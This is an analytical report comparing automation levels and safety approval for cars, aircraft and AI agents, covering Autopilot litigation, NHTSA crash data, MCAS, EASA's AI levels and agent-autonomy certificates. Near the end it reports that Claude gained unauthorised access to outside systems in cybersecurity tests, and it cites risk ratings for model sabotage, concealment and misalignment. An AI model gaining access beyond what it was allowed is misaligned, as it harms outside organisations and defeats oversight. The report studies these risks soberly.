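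The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group, argued in an appeal brief that punitive damages are unwarranted because Autopilot complied with industry standards, including SAE's. Compliance with one of SAE's technical standards may be good evidence of care, but J3016 cannot provide such evidence because it sets no requirements for a car to meet.

The third argument, made in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), is that by 2019 people generally understood they had to monitor a system like Autopilot. The brief's evidence includes a 2018 "level-by-level explainer" on a technology website. The article shows that the information was available, but not that ordinary drivers had read or understood it.

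Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing in a decision that became public in February 2026 that the trial evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. If the court upholds the finding of fault, the amount Tesla owes will still depend on the punitive award. Tesla argued after the trial that Florida law limits that award to three times the compensatory damages, which would bring the total to about $172 million, and that the Constitution limits it to no more than the compensatory damages, which would bring the total to about $86 million.

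Electrek reports that a Florida bill to limit the liability of makers of advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026, and that the state attorney general's office has since made overlapping arguments to the appeal court.

Other cases have ended without a ruling on who was responsible. In September 2026, Tesla settled a suit over a 2023 crash in California in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire engine, killing the car's driver. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), also reports that the judge had earlier called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a fraud claim to proceed. Settlements like this leave manufacturers and drivers with few rulings to guide them.

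### Britain's user-in-charge

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat of a vehicle that the government has authorised as self-driving becomes a "user-in-charge" while the self-driving feature is on. Prosecutors cannot charge that person with offences that arise from how the vehicle drives, such as speeding or running a red light. The user remains responsible for matters such as insurance and the condition of the car.

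The authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. Regulators can fine it or suspend its authorisation, and it commits a crime if it gives them false safety information or withholds information they need. Under a separate 2018 law, the insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, so an injured person does not have to prove a software defect.

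These rules are a deliberate defence against the moral crumple zone, but they have one weak point. The car can issue a "transition demand", requiring the user to take over within a set time. After that, the user loses the immunity even if they have not taken the wheel. Whether this is fair depends on how clear the warning is and how much time it gives the user, which regulators will have to judge for each system.

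The Act would not have protected either driver in the American cases. Vasquez was supervising an unfinished prototype, and McGee was using a feature that required his constant attention, so neither car would have qualified as self-driving. In Britain, people who supervise automation remain responsible, and they are the most exposed to blame for a lapse of attention. No court has applied the new immunity yet, because the main scheme has not started.

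### What a name leads drivers to expect

In a 2019 survey of 2,005 drivers, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, tested the names of five Level 2 systems: Autopilot, Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist. It asked each driver about two of the names, without telling them the make of car or what the system did.

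Of those who heard "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33% for any other name. About 6% thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other names. With about 800 answers for each name (2,005 × 2 ÷ 5), chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about five percentage points, so it is unlikely to explain the 15-point difference on taking hands off the wheel. However, the survey measured first impressions, and owners who have used a system for months may know better.

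A 2022 IIHS survey of about 600 regular users of three Level 2 systems found that 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPilot Assist users were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving. Super Cruise has a less suggestive name than Autopilot, but it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved roads, and its advertising emphasized this. Different kinds of people also buy Cadillacs, Teslas and Nissans, so the survey cannot separate the effects of design, advertising and type of owner.

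Tesla's own research found a smaller problem. In a survey that the company commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. The plaintiffs' expert in *Benavides* also conceded that she had no data showing that the name "Autopilot" confused users. Even 7% can be worrying on the road, because among the owners of 2 million cars it would mean about 140,000 people.

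Kim and colleagues attribute two findings to a 2021 work by Harms and colleagues but don't give sample sizes. Names containing "auto" or "automatic" made drivers feel less responsible for driving safely than names containing "assist". Before the first Level 3 car had gone on sale in Europe, 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car.

The 92% figure should be read with caution, because people may use "self-driving" loosely for any car that steers itself. Philip Koopman, the critic of J3016 from the previous section, made a similar objection to a 2021 survey by the research firm J.D. Power, in Streetsblog's *We’re Using The Wrong Tools To Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation*. The survey asked drivers to choose the right definition of a "fully automated, self-driving vehicle" and marked their answers against SAE's levels. Those who thought they knew most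 did worse. But J3016 rejects the term "self-driving" as ambiguous and treats "fully automated" as an incorrect description of a Level 4 feature, so one of the two answers the survey counted as correct was wrong. Specialists in vehicle technology and consumer education had helped design the survey, and their mistake is better evidence against using J3016 to teach the public than the drivers' answers were.

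### The Autopilot investigation

Surveys record what people believe. The American regulator NHTSA looked at what drivers had done in the seconds before a crash. It closed its investigation of Autopilot in April 2024 after examining 956 reported crashes. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) explains that it set aside 489 of them because the data were too thin, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The other 467 fell into three groups:

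| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 |
| The car left the road in slippery conditions | 145 |
| The driver switched off the steering feature by accident and the car left the road | 111 |

The frontal crashes killed 14 people. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that investigators could determine how long the hazard had been in view in 109 of the crashes. An attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact in 59 of these, and more than ten seconds before in 19 of those 59. In a set of 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

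These drivers had generally satisfied Tesla's attention checks, which relied on detecting hands on the wheel. The Drive described 11 crashes, from an earlier stage of the investigation, in which drivers had their hands on the wheel but took no evasive action. Nine of the cars gave no attention warning until the last minute before the collision. A driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone, so the checks were measuring hand contact rather than attention.

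NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined weak checks on drivers' attention with a system that did much of the driving, which left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do. It called Tesla an "industry outlier" among makers of Level 2 systems. When drivers tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, whereas the rival systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot", because most competitors used words such as "assist" or "team".

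Tesla recalled just over 2 million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings and controls. NHTSA then opened a second inquiry into whether the remedy worked, and later notified Tesla of 20 crashes that happened after the recall.

The investigation does not show that Autopilot crashes more often than other systems or than people driving unaided. Tesla's cars report some crashes automatically, while most rivals rely on customer complaints, so NHTSA did not simply compare crash rates. Investigators also could not measure what the drivers had believed. A driver who failed to brake may have trusted the car too much, or may have been looking at a phone, as they would have in any car.

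### How much of this is due to the levels

The best evidence compares systems that share a level, so the level cannot explain the differences it found.

| Evidence | What was compared | What could explain the difference |
|---|---|---|
| IIHS, 2019 | Five names, with no other information | The name |
| IIHS, 2022 | Regular users of three systems | Name, design, advertising or type of owner |
| NHTSA, 2024 | Autopilot and rival systems | Attention checks, steering design, possibly the name |

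Drivers may also seldom see the levels mentioned in their cars. Kim and colleagues found no mention of the levels in the owners' manuals of the Level 2 systems they examined. People are more likely to hear about them from the news, advertisements or a salesperson.

The levels themselves appear to cause some confusion. Kim and colleagues cite a study of J3016's wording, which found that people could make sense of "No Driving Automation" and "Full Driving Automation" but found no satisfactory term for Levels 2, 3 and 4. Some companies advertise systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel as "Level 2+", which is not a J3016 category. Marketing departments invented the label, but it works only because the levels are numbered. It suggests that the car is close to Level 3, although the driver still has to watch the road as closely as at Level 2.

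A level can also leave out what a buyer most needs to know. Two cars may both be Level 2 under J3016 but differ greatly in how well they detect that the driver has looked away, and NHTSA found that this difference mattered in fatal crashes.

None of these studies measures how the level itself changes drivers' behaviour. To do that, researchers would have to give three groups the same car, tell one group its level, describe the driver's job plainly to another and tell the third only the brand name, then record how long each group looked away from the road. The current evidence supports attributing some of drivers' overconfidence to names and design, but it doesn't show how much the levels themselves contribute.

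## Automation levels and safety approval in aviation

Researchers in aviation and process control have given people the same task with more or less automation, made the automation fail, and measured how well people recovered. Such experiments are rarer in the debate over cars. Researchers began sorting automation into levels in the 1970s, long before carmakers did. Aviation regulators approved autopilots and automatic landing without relying on those levels. They consider how bad a function's failure would be and demand stronger evidence when the consequences would be worse.

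### From ten levels to four functions

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described ten ways for a person and a computer to share the work of controlling an underwater robot. The table applies them to an airliner that needs a new route around a storm, using wording that later research made standard.

| Level | What the computer does about the storm |
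|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing. The crew plan and fly the detour |
| 2 | Lists every possible route |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Flies the recommended route if the crew approve |
| 6 | Flies it unless the crew cancel within a set time |
| 7 | Flies it, then always tells the crew |
| 8 | Flies it, and tells the crew only if they ask |
| 9 | Flies it, and tells the crew only if it decides to |
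| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the crew |

For a busy crew, the largest step is from Level 5 to Level 6. If the crew does not respond, the aircraft stays on course at Level 5 but turns at Level 6.

The scale is mostly about choosing and acting, so it leaves out who noticed the storm and who worked out where it was heading. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four functions and gave each its own level. The collision-avoidance system on airliners shows why that helps:

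| Function | What happens when another aircraft comes too close | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The system queries nearby aircraft for their height and distance | High |
| Analysing it | The system estimates which of them will come too close, and when | High |
| Choosing an action | The system gives one instruction, such as "climb" | Medium |
| Carrying it out | The pilot flies the climb | Low |

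On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can also fly the climb. That changes only the last row, and a single number for the whole system would not show which row changed.

Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". They wanted designers to choose each level of automation by its consequences for human performance, which assumes that someone can predict them. Official design advice also came to include levels. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors standard, lists them from high to low.

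### Whether levels predict human performance

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the best-known prediction about the degree of automation (DOA), which rises when automation does more within a function or takes over later functions, such as acting. They call it the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. It predicts that more automation improves results and lightens the workload while it works, but leaves people worse placed when it fails, because they have lost track of what is going on.

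Their evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by how well people did, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A value of +1 means perfect agreement, −1 means one ranking reverses the other, and 0 means no relation.

| Outcome | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 |
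| Performance after it fails | −0.34 |
| Workload people report | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |

The averages support the trade-off, but only nine of the experiments measured performance after a failure, and just five of those found that more automation made it worse. Rankings also discard the size of each effect, so readers cannot convert −0.34 into seconds lost or errors made.

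In the meta-analysis, the trade-off was sharpest where automation went from helping people understand a situation to choosing what to do. In the storm example, this is the step from drawing the storm on a map to recommending a route. Among the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for recovery. The −0.90 is less reliable than it looks because only two of the six experiments measured recovery.

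In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) tested how people recover when automation fails. They had 204 students watch simulated air traffic for aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. For half of the students, the automation highlighted pairs at the same altitude on converging paths and left the decision to the student. For the other half, it automatically moved one aircraft out of the way. Both versions missed the same six of 30 conflicts. Students with the simpler aid dealt with the missed conflicts faster, as the lumberjack effect predicts.

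Workload and fatigue mattered as well as the degree of automation. With either version, students caught fewer of the conflicts the automation missed when their workload or fatigue was above their own average, so detection could vary between people using identical automation and for the same person from one half-hour to the next. The automation failed in one conflict out of five. Cockpit equipment is far more reliable, and pilots who almost never see a failure may react quite differently.

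That gap between laboratory and workplace is the main complaint of Jamieson and Skraaning, two engineers who study control rooms. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone but students. The results of those four differed even for routine work. More automation helped airline pilots in one, made no difference in two and made performance worse in another. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, tested recovery, and it found no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning suspected that the concept of levels was at fault and that finer levels would not fix it.

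Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, had licensed crews carry out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews' awareness of the situation rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the prediction, and neither workload nor performance after a failure changed as expected.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself, whereas the failure in the simulator was a broken valve in the plant. The automation, which guided crews through tests of the plant's pressure-relief system, kept working. The cockpit equivalent is an engine failure with a working autopilot, where more automation ought to help.

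They had other objections too. The experiment did not measure routine performance for comparison. Its awareness test covered which readings mattered but not what the readings were, so an operator could do well without knowing whether a valve was open. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment might have missed a real effect. The operators also reported feeling more out of touch as automation increased. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their conclusion.

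The objection about the valve is strong, and it means the nuclear experiment cannot refute the lumberjack effect. But the objection does not provide the missing evidence for the effect, and Wickens and colleagues themselves call the effect's application to complex workplaces an open issue. If a system chooses actions, a regulator could reasonably treat that as a reason to test how people recover from its failures, but could not infer the test's result from the system's level of automation.

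### Airlines and the Pentagon give up on levels

Jamieson and Skraaning quote a 2013 report by a working group that advised the FAA. The report found that several airlines had begun with written policies defining levels of automation as a simple hierarchy. After using them in training and in flight, the airlines concluded that the hierarchy did not exist.

In a cockpit, the autopilot moves the flight controls, the autothrottle sets engine power, the flight director shows the pilot where to steer, and the flight management computer works out the route. Crews can use these in many combinations. A pilot who steers by hand with the autothrottle on is not plainly at a higher or lower level of automation than one who uses the autopilot and sets power by hand. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation.

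Jamieson and Skraaning report a similar experience among engineers who automate oil drilling. At a workshop in 2014, a speaker whose technical group had spent five or six meetings on levels of automation asked whether anyone there found them useful, and nobody did. This is a single anecdote, so it is weaker evidence than the airlines' change of policy, which followed real use.

The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts, gave the US Department of Defense the same advice. In its briefing slides for *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the board recommended that the department "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy" and develop a reference framework instead.

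The panel objected that levels direct attention to the computer, when success depends on how the computer and its operator work together. Levels also suggest that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission, but a drone might hold its altitude without help, propose a route for approval and leave the choice of target entirely to a person, all in the same minute. According to the slides, designers often overlook collaboration between people and machines, and commanders did not understand the trade-offs well.

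*DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, a Pentagon briefing (Bornstein, 2015), describes the replacement for numbered levels as a framework with three facets. One is the "cognitive echelon", or scope of control, which distinguishes the pilot of one aircraft from the commander of a whole mission. The other two cover how the division of work changes during a mission and what designers give up for each benefit. The framework is a better guide to design than a number, but it doesn't give procurement officers a cut-off for approving or rejecting a system.

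### Approval by consequence

Aviation regulators base their thresholds on the harm a failure could cause. Before approving a new airliner, they expect the manufacturer to list what each system does and work out what would happen to the aircraft, its crew and its passengers if that function stopped or went wrong. Each failure falls into one of five categories based on these effects. The category determines how rare the failure must be and how thoroughly developers must check any software involved.

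| Category | Worst effect | Highest average rate per flight-hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | A few deaths or serious injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | A significant loss of safety margin, a much busier crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
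| Minor | A slight loss of safety margin or a little more work | About 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

The figure of one in a billion began as a rough calculation from accident records. Airliners had been suffering about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the allowance equally:

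(1 in 1 million × 1/10) ÷ 100 = 1 in 1 billion

Nobody can check such a figure with test flights, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of parts they can test. If two computers each fail once in 100,000 hours and nothing can disable both together, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion. The rules also require that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe.

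This arithmetic does not work for software, because software never wears out and its faults are mistakes that were there from the start. The industry standard for airborne software, DO-178C, therefore grades the work required to find those mistakes. Developers must meet 71 objectives at Level A, 26 at Level D and none at Level E. At Level A, someone other than the author must check much of the work.

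These letters are levels too, but they rank software by the harm it could cause, regardless of how clever or independent it is. A few lines of code that move the tail may be Level A, while a sophisticated system that recommends films to passengers is Level E. Each letter also comes with a list of tasks the developer must complete.

### Automatic landing

Rules for landing in fog go further and make permission depend on the whole situation. Pilots descend to a decision height and must climb away if they cannot see the runway or its lights by then. International rules classify these approaches by decision height and by how far a pilot can see along the runway.

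| Category | Decision height | Visibility along the runway |
|---|---|---|
| I | 200 feet or higher | At least 550 metres |
| II | 100 to 200 feet | At least 300 metres |
| III | Below 100 feet, or none | Below 300 metres |

Pilots can land by hand in Category I, while Category III normally requires an automatic landing. The category applies to the operation, so an aircraft's capabilities alone do not permit it to land. To land in 200 metres of visibility, an airliner needs equipment that is approved for Category III and working that day. Its airline must have approval for such landings, and both pilots must have current training. The runway needs a sufficiently accurate radio beam, suitable lighting and backup power. If any of these is missing, the crew must wait or go elsewhere, even if the autopilot is as capable as before.

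The approval also depends on what a person could do after a failure. With a "fail-passive" system, the aircraft stays steady after a single fault, but the pilot must take over or climb away, and so needs to see something before touchdown. A "fail-operational" system can complete the landing after a single fault, so regulators allow it in thicker fog, where they do not rely on a pilot who cannot see to take over.

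An incident at Munich in November 2011 showed that the safety of an automatic landing depends on ground procedures as much as on the aircraft. The crew of a Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 chose to land automatically in weather that did not require it. Because visibility was good enough for Category I operations, controllers were not required to keep other aircraft clear of the radio beam guiding the autopilot, and were not doing so. A departing jet disturbed the beam and the 777 veered off the runway, though nobody was hurt.

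### A hazard rating that depended on the pilots

Ranking functions by harm works only if the ranking is right. Boeing's 737 MAX had a function called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. A false reading from a single sensor on each flight set it off repeatedly on a Lion Air plane in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines plane in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

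Boeing rated unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, two categories below catastrophic. For a fleet that flies a million hours a year, the limit for a major failure allows ten a year, while the limit for a catastrophic failure allows one in a thousand years. A catastrophic rating would also have ruled out a design in which one faulty sensor could activate MCAS.

The rating was that low because Boeing assumed pilots would quickly notice the movement, pull against it, correct it with the trim switches and, if necessary, follow a memorised procedure to cut power to the tail's motor. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examined those assumptions while the crash investigations were under way. In a statement on its recommendations, the NTSB said it was concerned that the pilots had not responded as Boeing assumed.

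Boeing had tested MCAS in a simulator by making the tail move, but had not simulated the faulty sensor that caused the movement. In the real flights, the false reading also triggered a stall warning that shook the control column, along with speed and altitude warnings. Aerospace America quotes the NTSB's finding that such alerts can add to pilots' workload, and that this combination did not prompt the crews to start the right procedure immediately. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described a gap between what Boeing and the FAA had assumed about pilots and what these crews experienced, according to AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019).

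Boeing's assumption had some basis, because a different Lion Air crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the day before the first crash and, with a third pilot in the cockpit, had landed safely. But a rating has to hold for the crews who will be flying, including tired ones with several alarms sounding. FAA guidance let manufacturers make assumptions about how pilots would respond, but it gave no clear direction on the effect of several alerts at once. One of the NTSB's seven recommendations was that safety assessments should consider every alert and indication that a failure could produce.

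MCAS would have ranked near the top of Sheridan and Verplank's scale because it acted without asking or telling the crew. That ranking might have prompted a useful question about how pilots would know what was happening. But it would not have distinguished MCAS from the many harmless airliner functions that make small corrections without telling anyone. The failure was that nobody checked the link between a fault and its consequence, which a scale of automation does not cover.

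### Nothing failed on Asiana 214

Certification by consequence begins with a list of failures, so it can miss an accident in which every system works as designed. In July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 approached San Francisco too high on a clear day. The pilot flying selected a mode for changing altitude, and the aircraft began to climb towards a height set earlier in case the crew had to abandon the landing. The pilot switched off the autopilot and reduced engine power to idle.

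In that mode, pulling the levers back put the autothrottle on hold. The pilot did not realise that it was no longer controlling speed, although it was still switched on. The aircraft slowed to about 103 knots, when it should have been flying at 137, and struck a sea wall short of the runway. Three passengers died.

The NTSB put the main blame on the crew, who mismanaged the descent, did not watch their speed and were slow to abandon the landing. It also found two contributing factors: the complexity of the automation and the way Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training explained it. Three pilots were in the cockpit, so the lapse involved more than one person.

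The pilots knew which systems were on, but those systems could behave in two very different ways while on, so an automation level would not have helped them. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues more generally that designers should concentrate on how the cockpit shows crews what the automation is doing, both when it fails and when it "performs as designed" but an accident still follows.

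Regulators have tried to close this gap. A rule the FAA adopted in 2013 requires equipment in new airliner designs to behave predictably and unambiguously where it matters to the crew. The rule came too late for the 777, which the FAA approved in 1995. Judging whether a display is unambiguous is also much less exact than counting failures per flight-hour.

### Europe's levels for AI in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is now combining levels with risk-based approval. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) set out four levels for AI, based on how the system and its human user share the work.

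| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0, Non-decisional information automation | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision |
| 1, Augmentation and assistance | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide |
| 2, Cooperation or collaboration | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight |
| 3, Advanced automation | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time |

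Level 1 includes both a display that highlights traffic and a system that recommends a manoeuvre. The 2014 meta-analysis found the sharpest trade-off at the boundary between these two functions, so two Level 1 systems may need quite different tests of how pilots cope when the system fails.

EASA wants the amount of evidence to match the safety risk and how much people rely on the system, as well as the system's level. For example, an AI tool might look for cracks in photographs of engine parts. If an engineer inspects every part anyway, EASA suggests that the tool may need no approval of its own. If the engineer uses the same software but inspects only the parts it flags, a cracked part could end up in flight, and the tool should have to qualify to a standard that fits the risk.

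The agency also writes that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask, among other things, whether the human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. The NTSB concluded that Boeing and the FAA had failed to establish something close to this for MCAS.

Most of this is still guidance or a proposal. According to EASA's AI plan of May 2023, the agency was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a design that existing rules do not fully cover. Another concept paper extended the guidance to Level 2 in March 2024.

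Formal rulemaking began on 10 November 2025, when EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the proposal was meant to prepare for requirements on AI assistance (Level 1) and human-AI teams (Level 2). Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would complete the rulemaking task in 2026. EASA's September paper lists the first proposal among the agency's recent work but does not list a second.

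Level 3 is at an earlier stage. On 3 June 2026 the agency published a draft concept paper that covers it for the first time, including operations where the responsible person is somewhere else or not present at all. The agency took comments until 12 August and still had to consolidate the text before using it as a basis for later rules (EASA, 2026).

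## How far the comparison with cars and aircraft carries over to AI

EASA's levels for AI, like the driving levels, describe how a system and a person share a job. The Levels of AGI rank ability instead. Morris and colleagues wrote that the driving levels had allowed clear discussion of policy and progress on autonomous vehicles, and they hoped their common scale could do the same for AGI.

The premise about cars is largely true, since "Level 3" came to mean the same thing to engineers and officials in many countries. The conclusion follows only if AGI levels share the features that made the driving levels useful, AI causes harm in similar ways, and regulators can get similar evidence about it.

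### One task with known limits

A driving automation level specifies whether the person in the driver's seat has to watch the road, but an AGI level includes no such instruction for users. Morris and colleagues expect a Level 5 car, which needs no human driver anywhere, to count only as a narrow system on their scale, though a highly skilled one. The 2023 version of ChatGPT counted as general, although a person had to start every task.

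Driving is also a single task, so SAE could list its parts once and say whether the driver or the car does each. AI models draft contracts, repair software and answer medical questions, and the division of work between person and model varies by task. A hospital might let a model sort appointment requests unsupervised but have a doctor check every dose it suggests. A single level for the model cannot describe both arrangements. Morris and colleagues use a separate autonomy scale for them.

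A driving feature has an operational design domain, such as motorways in dry weather. A general model usually has none, because developers sell it as useful for almost anything. Their usage policies forbid some purposes but do not describe the conditions in which the system works reliably. A company that builds the model into a product can set those limits. A bank, for instance, could let an agent read invoices and propose payments of up to $500, and block everything else. Those limits belong to the bank's product, so a regulator who examined only the model would not find them.

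### Users who mean harm

The driving levels treat the person as a safeguard who catches the system's mistakes. Some people use cars as weapons, but automation adds little to that danger. With AI, one of the main dangers is deliberate misuse by the person giving the instructions.

Anthropic (2026) described misuse of its models that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyber operations, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Only one case, of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's output), involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, which are its most capable. The cases show that people misuse models well below the top of any scale of ability. This doesn't mean weaker models are more dangerous, since Anthropic picked notable cases rather than a representative sample and limits access to some of its strongest models.

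Misuse also undermines the assumption that more human control means less risk. An attacker who directs an AI tool step by step keeps complete control of it, which puts the tool at the lowest level of autonomy. If duties increased only with autonomy, that tool would get the least oversight.

### Missing failure rates

Aviation regulators could derive their limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours from accident records, but nobody has such records for AI catastrophes. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk of sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low". Because these ratings are verbal, readers can't tell how much the estimate rose.

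Even for lesser incidents, counting failures is easier than calculating a rate. Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, or about one per 47,000 transcripts. But it had missed another set of transcripts involving internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Tests that ask a model to hack also reveal little about how often it would hack in ordinary work.

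Aircraft engineers can multiply the failure rates of independent parts, but copies of an AI model are not independent. Suppose a model that checks commands misses 1% of the dangerous ones. Adding an equally good, independent checker would cut the misses to 0.01%, while adding a copy that makes the same mistakes would leave them at 1%.

Aviation's method for software carries over better to AI. It sets the amount of checking by how much harm a fault could cause, so it doesn't require a failure rate.

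### Levels based on the user's role

The schemes most like the driving levels are scales of autonomy for AI agents. In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, Reavis (2026) asks whether AI needs a clear set of autonomy levels like those in other industries. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose five levels, each named after the user's role.

They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement. To show that this is a choice, they take one agent with a fixed model, tools and computer, and give it one request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. It could handle the request at any level:

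| Level and user's role | What the agent does | Control the user must have |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports while the user leads | Control of the plan and of whether the agent acts |
| 2, Collaborator | Reads reports while the user analyses the data | The ability to take over at any point |
| 3, Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, asking which topics to pursue | A way to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no |
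| 4, Approver | Works alone unless it gets stuck or needs a password or approval | Approval of consequential actions |
| 5, Observer | Produces the whole report alone | An emergency off switch |

Like a driving level, each of these levels specifies what the user has to do, not how much damage the agent could cause. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency. A rule based on autonomy alone would treat it more strictly than an agent that can empty a bank account but asks for approval first.

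*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of agents that companies build for themselves, adopts these five levels. It cites the driving levels as evidence that such scales can serve as a basis for regulation, and calls for stricter controls as autonomy rises. That makes sense for agents with the same tools, but an agent's tools can affect its risk more than its level of autonomy does.

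Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also adapted the driving levels, but only for autonomy, and they score an agent's effect on its surroundings separately. Their profile would show that the calculator agent is highly autonomous and nearly harmless, which is more useful to a regulator deciding which agents to examine. Feng and colleagues' levels are more useful to the agent's user, because each level comes with a role for the user and the controls needed to perform it.

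These scales do not yet provide a common language. Morris and colleagues use "consultant" for an AI that people call on for help (Level 2 on their autonomy scale), while Feng and colleagues use it for a human whom the AI calls on for advice (Level 3 on theirs).

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose a certificate that states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and operating environment. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent stays at or below that level. An outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it. Minor changes would get a faster review.

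This would correct two weaknesses in how regulators have used the driving levels. The maker would no longer assign the level, and the certificate would always specify the conditions of use.

The proposed test is less convincing. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches the pass mark, it is Level 5. If not, testers give it approvals, then advice, then more help until it passes. Suppose an agent scores 70% alone, 85% with approvals and 95% with advice. Its level depends on the pass mark:

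| Pass mark | Help needed to pass | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | None | 5 |
| 80% | Approvals | 4 |
| 90% | Advice | 3 |

Raising the pass mark gives the agent a lower autonomy level without changing its behaviour. This is backwards for a safety rule, because an agent that often fails without help may need more supervision. The test can also give the same level to an agent designed to ask for help and one that needs help because it is incompetent. A better model could make the incompetent agent fully autonomous, which is a good reason to require a new certificate when the model changes.

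In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues instead score the impact and oversight of an agent from the code that runs it. Feng and colleagues accept that reading code is cheaper and avoids the risks of running the agent, but object that it misses how the agent and its user interact.

They also criticise capability thresholds that ask whether an agent can complete a dangerous task autonomously. One agent might be able to earn its own money, while another can do so only after its user clicks "approve". Only the first would pass a pass-or-fail test, although a click is hardly an obstacle. Autonomy levels have a similar problem, because the two agents are at different levels but pose nearly the same risk.

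### Anthropic's usage threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic still listed as current in December 2026, labels its triggers "Capability or usage threshold". Usage matters most in the entry on misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. Anthropic applies it to AI systems that meet three conditions:

- People rely on them heavily.
- They have extensive access to sensitive assets.
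- They have a moderate capacity to pursue goals on their own and to conceal what they are doing.

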